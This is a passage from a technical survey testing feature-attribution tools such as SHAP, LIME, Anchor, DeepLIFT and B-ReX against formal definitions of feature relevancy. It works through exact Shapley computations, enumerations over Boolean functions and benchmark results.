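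The same caution applies to other graded references. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) scores each feature by the share of AXps that contain it. It compares these scores with the absolute values of LIME and SHAP scores using rank-biased overlap, the sum of absolute differences, and Kendall's tau, which is based on the number of feature pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders. A poor result on any of these measures may come entirely from disagreement among the relevant features. It is best to report I1 to I3 alongside a graded measure, so that readers can tell whether this is the case.

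### Choices that can decide the result

A conflict with relevancy can come from the exact score or from the tool's estimate of it. To tell which, a tester also has to compute the exact scores, which is one reason to use small classifiers or d-DNNF circuits.

I1 and I3 depend on whether a score is exactly zero. Estimates rarely are, so without a threshold almost every irrelevant feature would count as an I1 error and I3 would almost never occur. Even with an exact method, rounding can leave a tiny remainder where contributions should cancel, as they do for feature 1 at (1,1,1). For a three-feature Boolean classifier, all exact scores are multiples of 1/24, so any smaller nonzero score must be a rounding error. The gap between zero and the smallest possible nonzero score narrows as the number of features grows. With estimates, the threshold should reflect the size of the estimation error, and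 one should check whether the conclusion holds under a different threshold.

Relevancy over all inputs and SHAP scores based on a training set measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore sampled each circuit's inputs uniformly and gave the SHAP tool those samples as its data. Létoffé and colleagues recorded the samples that the SHAP tool drew and gave the same samples to the tool they were comparing it with.

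Relevancy depends only on which inputs are possible, whereas SHAP scores also depend on how likely each input is. If the features vary independently, and x1 and x3 are 1 with probabilities p1 and p3, the score of feature 3 at (1,0,1) is (1 − p1) × (1 − p3) / 2. This is 1/8 when both probabilities are 1/2, but drops to 0.0025 if p1 rises to 0.99 and p3 stays the same. Feature 3 is irrelevant in both cases, but a lenient threshold would count the second score as a success instead of an I1 error.

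**The baseline.** Many methods don't average over inputs but compare the instance with one fixed baseline input, often the one with every feature at 0. A Shapley score of this kind sets the features that aren't held to their baseline values. For the instance (1,0,1), the choice of baseline changes the verdict completely:

| Baseline | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
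| (0,0,0) | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | I1, I2, I3, I4 |
| (1,1,1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | I3 |

A feature that already has its baseline value always scores zero, even if it is necessary, as feature 2 is in the first row. This happens often with Boolean features, so a tester who runs a tool at its default settings may be testing the default baseline more than the method.

Marking a feature as missing avoids choosing a baseline but can cause other errors. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues allow a third value, "unassigned", and evaluate formulas with Kleene's three-valued logic. If x1 is unassigned and x2 and x3 are both 1, each half of the three-feature formula is unassigned, and so is the output. But when x2 and x3 are both 1, the output is 1 whatever x1 is, so this evaluation would miss the AXp {2,3}.

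**Signed or absolute values.** In the four-feature tree, ranking by absolute score puts feature 1, the irrelevant feature, first. But the output is 0, so one could count only negative scores as support for that output. Features 2, 3 and 4 would then rank above feature 1, which is a perfect ranking.

Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because an irrelevant feature plays no part in changing the output either, so its positive score measures nothing. The sign is unreliable in any case. For x1 AND (x2 OR x3) at (0,0,1), only feature 1 is relevant, but features 1, 2 and 3 score −0.417, −0.042 and 0.083, so feature 2 has the same sign as feature 1. Létoffé and colleagues report results for both signed and absolute rankings, which is sensible when users may read the scores either way.

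Relevancy sorts features into two groups, so it leaves many ties. Responsibility leaves fewer, but still a lot. At (1,0,1), features 1 and 2 have equal responsibility, while SHAP ranks the features 2, 1, 3. The rank-biased overlap is 0.38 if the tester breaks the tie by feature number and 0.88 if the tester breaks it the other way, although the scores are the same.

Corsi and Urbano describe three ways to handle ties without an arbitrary order. The first averages over all possible orders, which gives 0.63 here and which they recommend when one ranking is the reference. The second treats tied items as sharing a place, which gives 0.71 and suits features that really are equally important. The third corrects for the information lost through ties and suits comparisons without a reference. They also found that breaking ties by an identifier inflates the agreement between search engines, because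 items tied in both rankings then appear in the same order. Breaking ties by feature number would likewise inflate the agreement between two attribution methods if both gave many features a score of zero.

Some benchmarks train a network on a Boolean formula and use it to decide which features are relevant. This method is valid only if the network has learnt the formula completely. Suppose a network reproduces seven of the eight rows of the three-feature table but outputs 1 for (1,0,0). Then changing x3 alone flips its output at (1,0,1), so feature 3 is necessary to the network's prediction, and an attribution method is right to give it credit. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues avoid this problem by training every network to 100% accuracy. If some errors remain, one can work out relevancy from the network's own outputs instead of the formula.

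Even a network with perfect accuracy can have gradients that disagree with relevancy, because a truth table doesn't determine the network's output between 0 and 1. The expression x1·x2 + (1 − x1)·x3 matches the three-feature classifier on all eight inputs, and its gradient at (1,0,1) is zero for x3, which agrees with relevancy. Adding t·x3·(1 − x3) changes none of the eight outputs, but the gradient for x3 at that input becomes −t, where t can be any number. A gradient method could therefore pass the test on one network and fail it on another that computes the same Boolean function.

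## How exact Shapley scores compare with relevancy

For a small classifier, one can compute SHAP scores exactly, so estimation error can't explain a conflict with relevancy. The conflict has to come from the definition of the score, which adds up the changes in the average output φ as a feature joins different sets of held features. Sets that are already sufficient contribute nothing. When a feature joins an insufficient set, there are two possible results:

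- The feature completes a guarantee. The set becomes sufficient, and φ moves to the output being explained.
- The set remains insufficient, and φ only moves from one average to another.

By the theorem about σ, every relevant feature completes at least one guarantee and irrelevant features complete none. In a Boolean classifier, completing a guarantee always raises φ if the output is 1 and always lowers it if the output is 0, so these changes can't cancel. A score that counted only these changes would be zero for exactly the irrelevant features. All disagreement between Shapley scores and relevancy therefore comes from sets that stay insufficient when the feature joins. The table splits the three-feature classifier's scores into these two parts.

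| Instance | Feature | From completing a guarantee | From other changes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,1) | 1 | −5/24 | −1/24 | −1/4 |
| (1,0,1) | 2 | −6/24 | −3/24 | −3/8 |
| (1,0,1) | 3 | 0 | 3/24 | 1/8 |
| (1,1,1) | 1 | 1/24 | −1/24 | 0 |
| (1,1,1) | 2 | 7/24 | 2/24 | 3/8 |
| (1,1,1) | 3 | 1/24 | 2/24 | 1/8 |

The whole score of the irrelevant feature 3 at (1,0,1) comes from the other changes. For feature 1 at (1,1,1), two changes cancel, one of each kind.

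Marques-Silva and Huang suggest a similar cause. They think that some sets of features should not count when explaining a prediction, although in game theory any group of players can form a team. The average for an insufficient set can include inputs on which the classifier behaves quite differently than it does at the instance, such as those with x1 = 0 when the instance is (1,0,1).

### All Boolean functions of four features

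To find out how common the conflicts are, Huang and Marques-Silva examined all 65,536 Boolean functions of four features. They computed every exact Shapley score for the 16 instances of each function, 1,048,576 instances in total, and checked for issues I1 to I4. Marques-Silva and Huang later added I5 to I7 and left out the two constant functions, which can't show any of the issues.

| Issue | Functions with at least one case | Cases | Share of all instances |
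|---|---|---|---|
| I1: irrelevant feature gets credit | 99.67% | 781,696 | 53% to 56% |
| I2: irrelevant outranks relevant | 61.72% | 105,184 | 10.0% |
| I3: relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 43,008 | at most 4.1% |
| I4: I1 and I3 together | 3.96% | 5,728 | 0.5% |
| I5: irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.90% | 1,664 | 0.2% |
| I6: irrelevant and relevant share a sign | 55.03% | 109,632 | 10.5% |
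| I7: I2 with the same sign | 11.65% | 11,776 | at most 1.1% |

The two papers report the percentage of functions with each issue, which makes the issues look more common than they are. A function counts as affected if even one of its 16 instances shows the issue. I2 occurs in 62% of the functions but only 10% of the instances, because an affected function has it in an average of 2.6 instances.

For a given instance and output, a function is determined by which of the 15 possible sets of changes flip the output, and the relevant features are those in the minimal sets that do. Counting the possibilities gives 585,472 instances with at least one irrelevant feature. There are more I1 cases than that, so the I1 figure must count features and has to be converted into a share of instances. These instances have 816,384 irrelevant features in total, of which 96% get a nonzero score. The other 34,688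 score zero, so at most that many of these instances avoid I1, which gives the range in the table.

The figures for I2, I4 and I6 must count instances. The enumeration treats all four features, all 16 inputs and both outputs alike, so a count of features or pairs of features would be divisible by 128, and these three figures are not. I5 can occur only once per instance. For I3 and I7, the arithmetic doesn't show which unit was counted, so the table gives an upper limit.

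I2 can only occur in an instance that has an irrelevant feature, and it occurs in 18% of those. So when an instance of a four-feature function has an irrelevant feature, that feature's exact score is almost always nonzero, but it usually still ranks below the relevant features.

I1 is so common because it appears in the simplest functions. For example, x1 AND x2 outputs 0 at (0,1), and feature 2 is irrelevant because x1 = 0 is enough to fix that output. But when x1 is free, fixing x2 at 1 raises the average output from 1/4 to 1/2, so feature 2 gets a Shapley score of 1/8. Only 214 of the non-constant functions avoid I1. One of them is the XOR of all four features, where every feature is necessary to every instance.

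These rates don't carry over to larger classifiers. In a random function of m features, the probability that a given feature is irrelevant to a given instance is at most

1/2 × (3/4)^(m − 1)

The factor 1/2 is the probability that changing the feature alone leaves the output unchanged. The feature must also not form a CXp with any of the other m − 1 features, which has probability 3/4 for each. For 20 features, the limit on the share of irrelevant features is 0.2%, whereas the actual share for four features is 19%. Among all functions of 20 features, irrelevant features are therefore rare, and so are the conflicts that need one. But the classifiers that people train tend to follow simpler rules than random functions of 20 features do.

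### Examples of any size

Huang and Marques-Silva proved that the conflicts don't depend on having few features. Their construction for I1 works for any number n of features from three upwards. It starts with two different, non-constant functions κ1 and κ2 of n − 1 features, chosen so that κ2 is 1 wherever κ1 is 1. The new feature n selects between them:

κ(x1, ..., xn) = κ1(x1, ..., xn−1) if xn = 0, and κ2(x1, ..., xn−1) if xn = 1

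For the instance, take an input with xn = 1 at which both functions are 0. The output is then 0.

1. Feature n is irrelevant. Suppose a sufficient set includes n. Then κ2 is 0 on every input that agrees with the rest of the set. There κ1 must be 0 too, since κ2 is 1 wherever κ1 is. The rest of the set therefore guarantees the output without n.
2. Feature n has a positive score. While xn is free, φ is halfway between the average of κ1 and the average of κ2. Holding xn at 1 moves φ to the average of κ2, which is never lower. If no other feature is held, it is strictly higher, because the two functions differ.

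Setting κ1 = x1 AND x2 and κ2 = x1 gives the earlier example, x1 AND (x2 OR x3), where feature 3 scores 0.083 at (0,0,1).

The proof covers an everyday situation in which an applicant is rejected despite having a feature that can only help. The feature is irrelevant to the rejection, but its exact score is positive unless the classifier never uses it. Likewise, if an applicant is accepted despite having a feature that can only hurt, that feature is irrelevant to the acceptance but has a negative score if the classifier uses it. In a monotonic classifier, every feature can push the output only one way, so I1 appears whenever a feature the classifier uses has a value that favours the output the classifier did not give.

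For I3, Huang and Marques-Silva use two copies of the same function, each with its own features, and a switch that selects which copy gives the output. In the instance, both copies have the same inputs and return 1. The smallest case is the three-feature classifier at (1,1,1), where x1 is the switch.

The switch is relevant because, if all the features of the selected copy are held but the switch is left free, the other copy can still produce a 0. Holding the switch rules this out. Yet its Shapley score is exactly zero. For any set of held features, let a be the average output of the unselected copy and b the average output of the selected one. Holding the switch moves φ from (a + b)/2 to b, a change of (b − a)/2. Each set has a mirror image, which holds in each copy what the original set holds in the other. The mirror image has the same size and therefore the same weight, but its change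 is (a − b)/2, so the changes cancel.

Similar constructions produce I4 for any even number of features from four up, and I5 for any number from four up. They show that these conflicts exist at every size but give little indication of how common they are. The paper also derives lower bounds on the number of affected functions, which it describes as fairly loose. With four features, the bounds are 249 functions for I1 and 2 for I4, whereas the enumeration found 65,320 and 2,592.

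### Trees and circuits trained on data

The circuits made from trained decision trees are a better guide to what happens in practice. Huang and Marques-Silva made them for six benchmark datasets with Boolean features and went through every possible input. In the last two columns of the table, K is again 2 when there are six features and 3 when there are nine or ten.

| Circuit | Features | Instances | Instances with I2 | Irrelevant feature wrongly in the top K | Relevant feature wrongly in the bottom K |
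|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corral | 6 | 64 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| mux6 | 6 | 64 | 59.4% | 0% | 59.4% |
| 3of9 | 9 | 512 | 56.6% | 30.9% | 36.7% |
| xd6 | 9 | 512 | 56.3% | 45.7% | 56.3% |
| mof3710 | 10 | 1,024 | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
| par5+5 | 10 | 1,024 | 32.3% | 0% | 32.3% |

In total, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in 995 of the 3,200 instances (31%), three times the share among four-feature functions. Neither I3 nor I4 occurs in any of the circuits.

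Mux6 and xd6 have similar error rates, with more than half of the instances out of order in each, but the consequences for a user differ. In mux6, the errors never affect the top two places, so someone who looks only at the two highest scores would always find relevant features. In xd6, an irrelevant feature is wrongly among the top three in almost half of the instances. For example, at the input (0,0,0,1,0,1,0,0,0), the irrelevant features 4 and 6 rank second and third, above six relevant features.

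The counts for corral are easy to check by hand because they match those for the formula (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4) with two extra features that have no effect. At (0,1,0,0) the output is 0, and the CXps are {1} and {3,4}.

| Feature | Relevant | Degree of responsibility | Exact SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1 | −0.349 |
| 2 | no | 0 | 0.109 |
| 3 | yes | 1/2 | −0.099 |
| 4 | yes | 1/2 | −0.099 |

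Feature 2 can only help make the output 1, and it already has the value 1, so this is the situation in the proof for I1. Here feature 2's score is also slightly higher than those of features 3 and 4. The same happens in the 4 of the formula's 16 instances where exactly one of the four features is 1, which gives the 25% in the table.

A circuit represents the tree as trained, which may differ from the rule behind the dataset. The labels in par5+5 depend on whether the number of 1s among five particular features is odd or even. A classifier that had learnt this rule would have no I1 cases, because those five features would be necessary to every instance and the other five would score zero. The circuit has 2,461 I1 cases, so the tree can't have learnt the rule. The conflicts are still real, since both relevancy and the scores are computed from the circuit, but the rate for par5+5 comes from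 a poor classifier.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) extends the test to features with more than two values. It uses two decision trees from earlier publications: a medical tree with nine features, and a tree that judges whether a fruit is ripe from six features, such as colour and texture. I2 occurs in 151 of 768 instances (20%) of the medical tree and in 82 of 486 (17%) of the ripeness tree. The paper also tests decision diagrams built from five public datasets, using up to 200 instances of each dataset. I2 occurs in between 11.5% and 33.3% of these instances.

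One patient in the medical tree is over five years old, lives in a rural area, and has neither vomiting nor petechiae, which are small spots under the skin. The AXps are {age, zone} and {age, vomiting}. Petechiae appear in neither, so they are irrelevant, but they score −0.143, while vomiting and zone score only 0.045 each. This again follows the pattern of the proof, in reverse. Petechiae alone are enough for the tree to output 1, so although this patient gets a 1 without them, their absence can only count against that output.

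That score is calculated as if half of all patients had petechiae. If only 5% had them and the features varied independently, the score would shrink to a tenth of its size, about −0.014, and petechiae might no longer outrank the relevant features. I2 may therefore occur at a different rate among real patients.

Relevant features with a score of zero were rarer. Huang and Marques-Silva found two such instances in the medical tree, both involving the patient's zone.

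### When the output is a number

Numerical outputs allow more severe conflicts, because the average can then lie on either side of the output being explained. No Boolean function of four features has issue I8, where all the credit goes to irrelevant features, but a small tree with numerical outputs does. Létoffé and colleagues work through the scores for this tree, which can be read as predicting how many extracurricular activities a student takes up. Feature 1 is whether the student is in the honours programme, feature 2 is whether the household is urban, and feature 3 is the field of study.

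| Student | Humanities | Arts | Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours, any household | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Not honours, non-urban | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Not honours, urban | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The prediction is 1 for an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences. Honours status alone guarantees a 1, and no student without honours status gets one, so changing that status is the only way to change the prediction. The only AXp and the only CXp are therefore both {1}, which makes the household and the field irrelevant.

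The average prediction is 17/12 over all students, 5/3 over urban students and 1/2 over science students, urban or not. Once honours status is held, it is 1. The score of feature 1 is therefore

Sv(1) = 1/3 × (1 − 17/12) + 1/6 × (1 − 5/3) + 1/6 × (1 − 1/2) + 1/3 × (1 − 1/2) = 0

Fixing honours status lowers the average if the field is unknown, because the values of 4 and 7 for arts students make that average high. It raises the average if the field is already fixed at sciences. These two effects cancel exactly, so honours scores 0. Household scores 1/12 and field scores −1/2, so the order by absolute score is field, household, honours.

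The 4 and the 7 belong to arts students without honours status, who differ from this student in at least two features. Call these two predictions a for non-urban and b for urban students. The scores are then:

- honours: (18 − a − 2b) / 36
- household: (b − a) / 36
- field: −(a + 2b) / 36

As long as neither a nor b is 1, the explanations of this student's prediction stay the same. The scores do not.

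| a | b | Honours | Household | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 0.083 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.083 | −0.083 | −0.417 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.389 | 0.056 | −0.111 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping the 4 and the 7 reverses the sign of the household's score. Replacing them with 0 and 2 makes honours status rank first. If both are 0, the tree returns x1 and the scores agree with relevancy. When the outputs are real counts, the averages at least have a meaning, because the scores divide up the difference between this student's prediction and the average prediction. But if the numbers are only codes for categories, the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of numbering.

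Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, respond to the criticism that such examples are artificial because they treat classes as numbers. They turn to regression models, whose outputs are meant to be numbers. Their simplest family extends the earlier two-feature example of I8, which is the case α = 1/4, to any α other than 0:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
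|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 − 6α |
| 0 | 1 | 1 + 2α |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1,1), the average output is 1 − α with nothing held fixed, 1 + α with x2 held fixed, and 1 whenever x1 is held fixed. The same cancellation as before gives the relevant feature 1 a score of 0, while the irrelevant feature 2 scores α, which can be made as large as one likes. Huang and Marques-Silva give a version with whole numbers, in which the output is 3 when x1 is 1, and otherwise 4 when x2 is 1 and 0 when x2 is 0. Feature 1 then scores 0 and feature 2 scores 1/2.

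Many regression models take real-valued inputs, and their outputs vary continuously. Almost any change to an input would alter the output slightly, so relevancy needs a tolerance δ. A set of features is then sufficient if fixing those features at the instance's values keeps the output within δ of the instance's output. The other definitions stay the same.

One might hope that continuity would prevent the conflict, since the examples so far rely on sudden jumps between outputs. A stronger condition is Lipschitz continuity, which requires the change in output to be at most some constant times the change in input. Researchers use it to make models robust to small alterations of the input. But Létoffé and colleagues found models that meet this condition and still give all the credit to an irrelevant feature. One of them has two features between 0 and 2, and its formula simplifies to

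f(x1, x2) = 1 + (x1 − 1) × g

where g depends on the inputs as follows:

| | x2 up to 1 | x2 above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 below 1 | 1 | 14·x2 − 13 |
| x1 above 1 | 3 | 5 − 2·x2 |

The instance is (1,1), with output 1. If x1 is 1, the second term vanishes and the output is 1 whatever x2 is. Changing x1 alone to 0 lowers the output to 0. So for any small δ, feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant. If both features are uniformly distributed, the average output is 1/2 with neither feature held, 3/2 with x2 held and 1 with x1 held. These are the averages of the two-feature table for α = 1/2, so feature 1 scores 0 and feature 2 scores 1/2.

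Lipschitz continuity doesn't remove the conflict because it limits only how steeply the output can change. The score compares averages over the full range of both features, and even a gradual change adds up over that distance. Létoffé and colleagues also show that the conflict remains even if the model is required to be differentiable any number of times.

For numerical outputs, a relevant feature can have a score of zero for a harmless reason. Suppose a model returns x1, with x1 uniform between 0 and 2, and we explain its output at x1 = 1. Feature 1 is the only feature the model uses, but its score is zero because the output equals the average, so there is no difference to divide up. This doesn't explain the other examples. In the two-feature table, the output differs from the average by α, and the whole difference goes to the feature that can't change the prediction on its own and isn't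 needed to guarantee it.

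## How practical explanation tools compare with relevancy

Most people who explain predictions use software that estimates scores, so they never see an exact one. When a tool disagrees with relevancy, the cause may be errors in its estimates, the definition of the score, or both. More samples can fix only the errors in the estimates.

### The SHAP tool and the scores it estimates

Huang and Marques-Silva measured the estimation error on the six circuits for which they had exact scores. They ran the public SHAP software on all 3,200 instances. Its output never matched the exact scores, so they compared the rankings and counted the wrongly ordered pairs.

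| Circuit | Pairs of features | Instances | Same order | More than four wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corral | 15 | 64 | 0 | 4 |
| mux6 | 15 | 64 | 50 | 0 |
| 3of9 | 36 | 512 | 63 | 60 |
| xd6 | 36 | 512 | 0 | 448 |
| mof3710 | 45 | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 |
| par5+5 | 45 | 1,024 | 0 | 723 |

The tool got the whole order right in 113 instances (3.53%) and had more than four wrong pairs in 2,259 (71%). This is still much better than a random order, which would get about 22 or 23 of the 45 pairs wrong. Of the mof3710 instances, 92% had between 5 and 12 wrong pairs.

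Ties may account for some of the errors. Huang and Marques-Silva don't say how they counted pairs with equal exact scores, which are common in simple Boolean functions. In corral, two features never affect the output, so both have an exact score of zero in all 64 instances. Estimates rarely tie, so if a pair counted as wrong whenever its exact scores tied but its estimates differed, no corral instance could be free of errors. They also don't report how many samples they gave the tool, so the 3.53% is hard to apply to other uses of SHAP.

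Relevancy concerns only how relevant features rank against irrelevant ones, and estimation error can remove a conflict, where an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, as well as create one. At (0,1,0,0) in corral, the irrelevant feature 2 outranks the relevant features 3 and 4 by only about 0.01 in absolute score, so a slightly larger error in the right direction would put the relevant features first. One therefore can't add the tool's error rate to the 31% of instances in which the exact scores rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. Huang and Marques-Silva also checked the tool's own scores against relevancy and again found irrelevant features above relevant ones.

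Lee and colleagues examined estimation error more directly by testing two estimators of the same score. Both come from Captum, a library of attribution methods for neural networks. Sampled Shapley values average a feature's contributions over random orderings of the features, while KernelSHAP fits a weighted linear model to random sets of features. On a network with hand-set weights that computes an AND, the mean squared error was 0.010 for sampled Shapley values and 0.355 for KernelSHAP. On an OR, the errors were 0.010 and 0.352, respectively.

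That benchmark computes its reference by setting features to a baseline value, so these errors don't measure agreement with relevancy. But two estimates of the same number with such different errors must differ from each other by about 0.5 on average. Too few samples are a more likely cause of KernelSHAP's errors than its use of a linear model for non-linear behaviour, which is the explanation Lee and colleagues give. The linear model can't be the whole explanation, because fitting it to every set of features gives the exact Shapley values.

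### Networks trained on AND, OR and XOR

Tritscher and colleagues wanted to explain a system for detecting fraud in business records, where many columns are categorical. In *Evaluation of Post-hoc XAI Approaches Through Synthetic Tabular Data*, they tested eight attribution methods on networks trained on their 12-feature datasets, whose formulas ignore most of the features. They scored the methods by exact top-k overlap.

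According to the University of Würzburg's summary, many of the methods failed on a plain XOR. They did better on formulas made of AND and OR, but their performance fell quickly as the formulas grew.

If a network is correct on all 4,096 inputs, it computes the same function as the formula, so relevancy avoids two objections. The first is that a network may not use all the features that determine the labels. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on images whose labels depended on objects in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy but used only the objects at the edge. Second, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues criticise several tabular-data benchmarks for defining the true importance of features without reference to the model.

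Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 and added their own tool, B-ReX. Their other tools came from Captum, at its default settings:

- Saliency uses the size of the gradient.
- Input × Gradient multiplies the gradient by the feature's value.
- DeepLIFT compares the network's activity on the input with its activity on a baseline and passes the difference back to the features.

The table shows how often each tool's top features were exactly the relevant ones. The last two rows are calculations for comparison. They assume that the AND and OR formulas have two variables, as the XOR formula does, and that a feature is relevant if its degree of responsibility is above zero.

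| | AND | OR | XOR | (x1 XOR x2) AND (x3 XOR x4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 99% | 99% | 100% | 64% |
| DeepLIFT | 96% | 81% | 83% | 73% |
| Sampled Shapley values | 88% | 88% | 69% | 54% |
| Saliency | 84% | 74% | 68% | 77% |
| Input × Gradient | 14% | 64% | 20% | 31% |
| KernelSHAP | 7% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Random order of the 12 features | 5% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Best possible if every feature at 0 scores zero | 25% | 75% | 25% | 31% |

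KernelSHAP did about as well as a random ordering of the features. The definition of the Shapley value can't be the cause. On XOR, exact SHAP scores would be equal and non-zero for the two XOR variables and zero for the ten unused features, which is a perfect result on every input. The failure must come from the estimate or the settings, so these figures are very little evidence about Shapley values themselves.

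Input × Gradient has a different problem. If false is encoded as 0, the multiplication gives every false feature a score of zero, even when it is the reason for the output. In 0 AND 1, for example, the only relevant feature is the 0. The method can then succeed only if all the relevant features are 1, which gives the limits in the last row. Its results are close to these limits, including the unusually good one for OR. Using the operand test to decide which features are relevant, and leaving out inputs where it finds none, gives similar limits.

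A baseline of all zeros would impose the same limits on DeepLIFT and sampled Shapley values, since a feature that already has its baseline value gets no credit. But these two tools reached 96% and 88% on AND, far above 25%. So an all-zero baseline may explain the worst results in the table, but not the errors of DeepLIFT and sampled Shapley values.

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues also tested two families of longer formulas, each with a fixed form. One alternates AND and OR, starting with (x1 AND x2) OR x3, and the other alternates XOR and AND, starting with (x1 XOR x2) AND x3.

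| | AND/OR, 3 variables | AND/OR, 10 variables | XOR/AND, 3 variables | XOR/AND, 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 77% | 66% | 75% | 38% |
| Sampled Shapley values | 70% | 49% | 40% | 15% |
| DeepLIFT | 65% | 47% | 25% | 12% |
| Saliency | 46% | 38% | 23% | 24% |
| KernelSHAP | 5% | 4% | 3% | 0.4% |

Most tools get worse as the formula grows, as Tritscher and colleagues had found. The measure may contribute to this, because an input fails if even one feature is misplaced, and a longer formula usually has more relevant features to place.

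The results for Input × Gradient in the AND/OR family alternate between high and low instead. From three to ten variables, they are 45%, 1%, 38%, 5%, 49%, 9%, 33% and 3%. Formulas with an odd number of variables end in OR and output 1 for about two thirds of inputs, while those with an even number end in AND and output 1 for about a third. In a formula made only of AND and OR, the relevant features for an output of 0 all have the value 0, so this method misses them all.

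### Random formulas and the B-ReX tool

Because two hand-picked families can't represent Boolean formulas in general, Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues generated ten random formulas for each size from three to ten variables, once with only AND and OR and once with NOT and XOR as well. For the gradient-based methods, they trained a network on each formula. They then measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each tool's scores and the true responsibilities, where lower is better.

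B-ReX estimates responsibility without looking inside the model:

1. It splits the features into a few blocks.
2. It masks different combinations of blocks, by marking their features as unassigned, and records which combinations change the output.
3. For each block, it looks for the smallest number k of other blocks to mask so that the output depends on this one. Every feature in the block gets the score 1/(k + 1), or 0 if no combination works.
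4. It repeats the process inside each block with a non-zero score. Later splits put features with high scores into smaller blocks, so it examines them more closely.

This is faster than trying all sets of features, but it can go wrong because k counts blocks rather than features. B-ReX also never returns to a block that scored 0, so it can't recover any relevant feature it missed there.

| | AND/OR, 3 variables | AND/OR, 10 variables | With NOT and XOR, 3 variables | With NOT and XOR, 10 variables |
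|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.021 | 0.072 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.047 | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.105 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.046 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.109 |
| Saliency | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.122 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.094 | 0.175 | 0.139 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.127 | 0.206 | 0.160 | 0.303 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.499 | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.342 |

Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input, was about as good as DeepLIFT. Ten formulas per size are too few to tell which is better. B-ReX's lead is more convincing. For ten variables with NOT and XOR, its divergence is 0.072 ± 0.012, compared with 0.105 for the next best tool.

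But B-ReX had an advantage, since the test measures closeness to responsibility and B-ReX is the only one of these tools that tries to estimate it. Its developers also ran the comparison, and they left the other tools at their default settings. A fairer comparison would tune those tools, especially KernelSHAP, whose results on the simple formulas were no better than chance. In the earlier table, DeepLIFT and Saliency both beat B-ReX on (x1 XOR x2) AND (x3 XOR x4), so B-ReX isn't always the best choice.

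The divergences also don't show whether a tool respects relevancy, since any difference from responsibility raises them. Even the exact SHAP scores of the three-feature classifier had divergences of 0.10 and 0.14. If Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues also used logarithms to base 2, the divergence of 0.139 for sampled Shapley values on three-variable formulas is about what we would expect without any estimation error. They don't report how often each tool gave credit to irrelevant features in the random formulas, which would be the most useful figure for testing relevancy.

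### LIME, SHAP and Anchor against formal explanations

Other tests use models trained on real data and compare the tools with AXps. Several of these tests cover Anchor, a successor to LIME that selects features instead of scoring them. Anchor looks for a small set of feature values that usually keeps the output the same when the other features change. A solver can check whether the set guarantees the output.

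In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) assessed Anchor and LIME explanations of boosted trees on five datasets. They call an explanation optimistic if some input matches it but gets a different output, and pessimistic if it includes unnecessary features. Anchor's explanations were optimistic for more than 99% of the instances in two datasets and more than 80% in two others. LIME's explanations were often more pessimistic than Anchor's, but neither tool's were consistently less optimistic.

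One example is a small model that sorts animals into seven classes. It classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchor explains this with four facts: the animal has no hair, gives no milk, has no teeth according to the data, and has no fins. All four are also true of the toad in the same dataset, which the model classifies as an amphibian. An AXp for the pit viper consists of six facts: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

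Besides leaving out facts that the guarantee needs, Anchor's explanation in this example includes at least one feature that is irrelevant to every prediction. The model has seven trees, one for each class, and each tree tests a single feature, so the model can use at most seven features. The AXp contains six of these, and hair and teeth are not among them. Anchor's explanation includes both, so the model must ignore at least one feature that Anchor lists.

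However, optimistic and pessimistic explanations need not contain irrelevant features. At (1,1,1) in the three-feature classifier, the set {3} is optimistic because x3 = 1 doesn't guarantee the output, but feature 3 is relevant. The set {1,2,3} is pessimistic because it would still guarantee the output if one dropped either feature 1 or feature 3, yet all three features are relevant. The 99% and 80% therefore measure how often explanations fail to guarantee the output, not how often they credit irrelevant features.

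The test is also strict, since a single exception makes an explanation optimistic, and the exception may be a combination of features that no real animal or person has. Anchor is only designed to be right most of the time. *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, 2019) uses a more graded test. It expresses the model and Anchor's explanation as a logical formula, then estimates how many inputs support the explanation by approximately counting the formula's solutions. An explanation that fails on one input in a million therefore scores much better than one that fails on half of all inputs.

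*Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) tests instead whether the tools find the features that occur most often in AXps. It can do this because its classifiers are simple enough that many AXps can be listed quickly. For SHAP, the test takes the five features with the highest scores and counts how many are among the five most common in the AXps. For Anchor, it compares the features in Anchor's explanation with the same number of most common features. The datasets are Adult, which has census records, and Spambase, which has emails.

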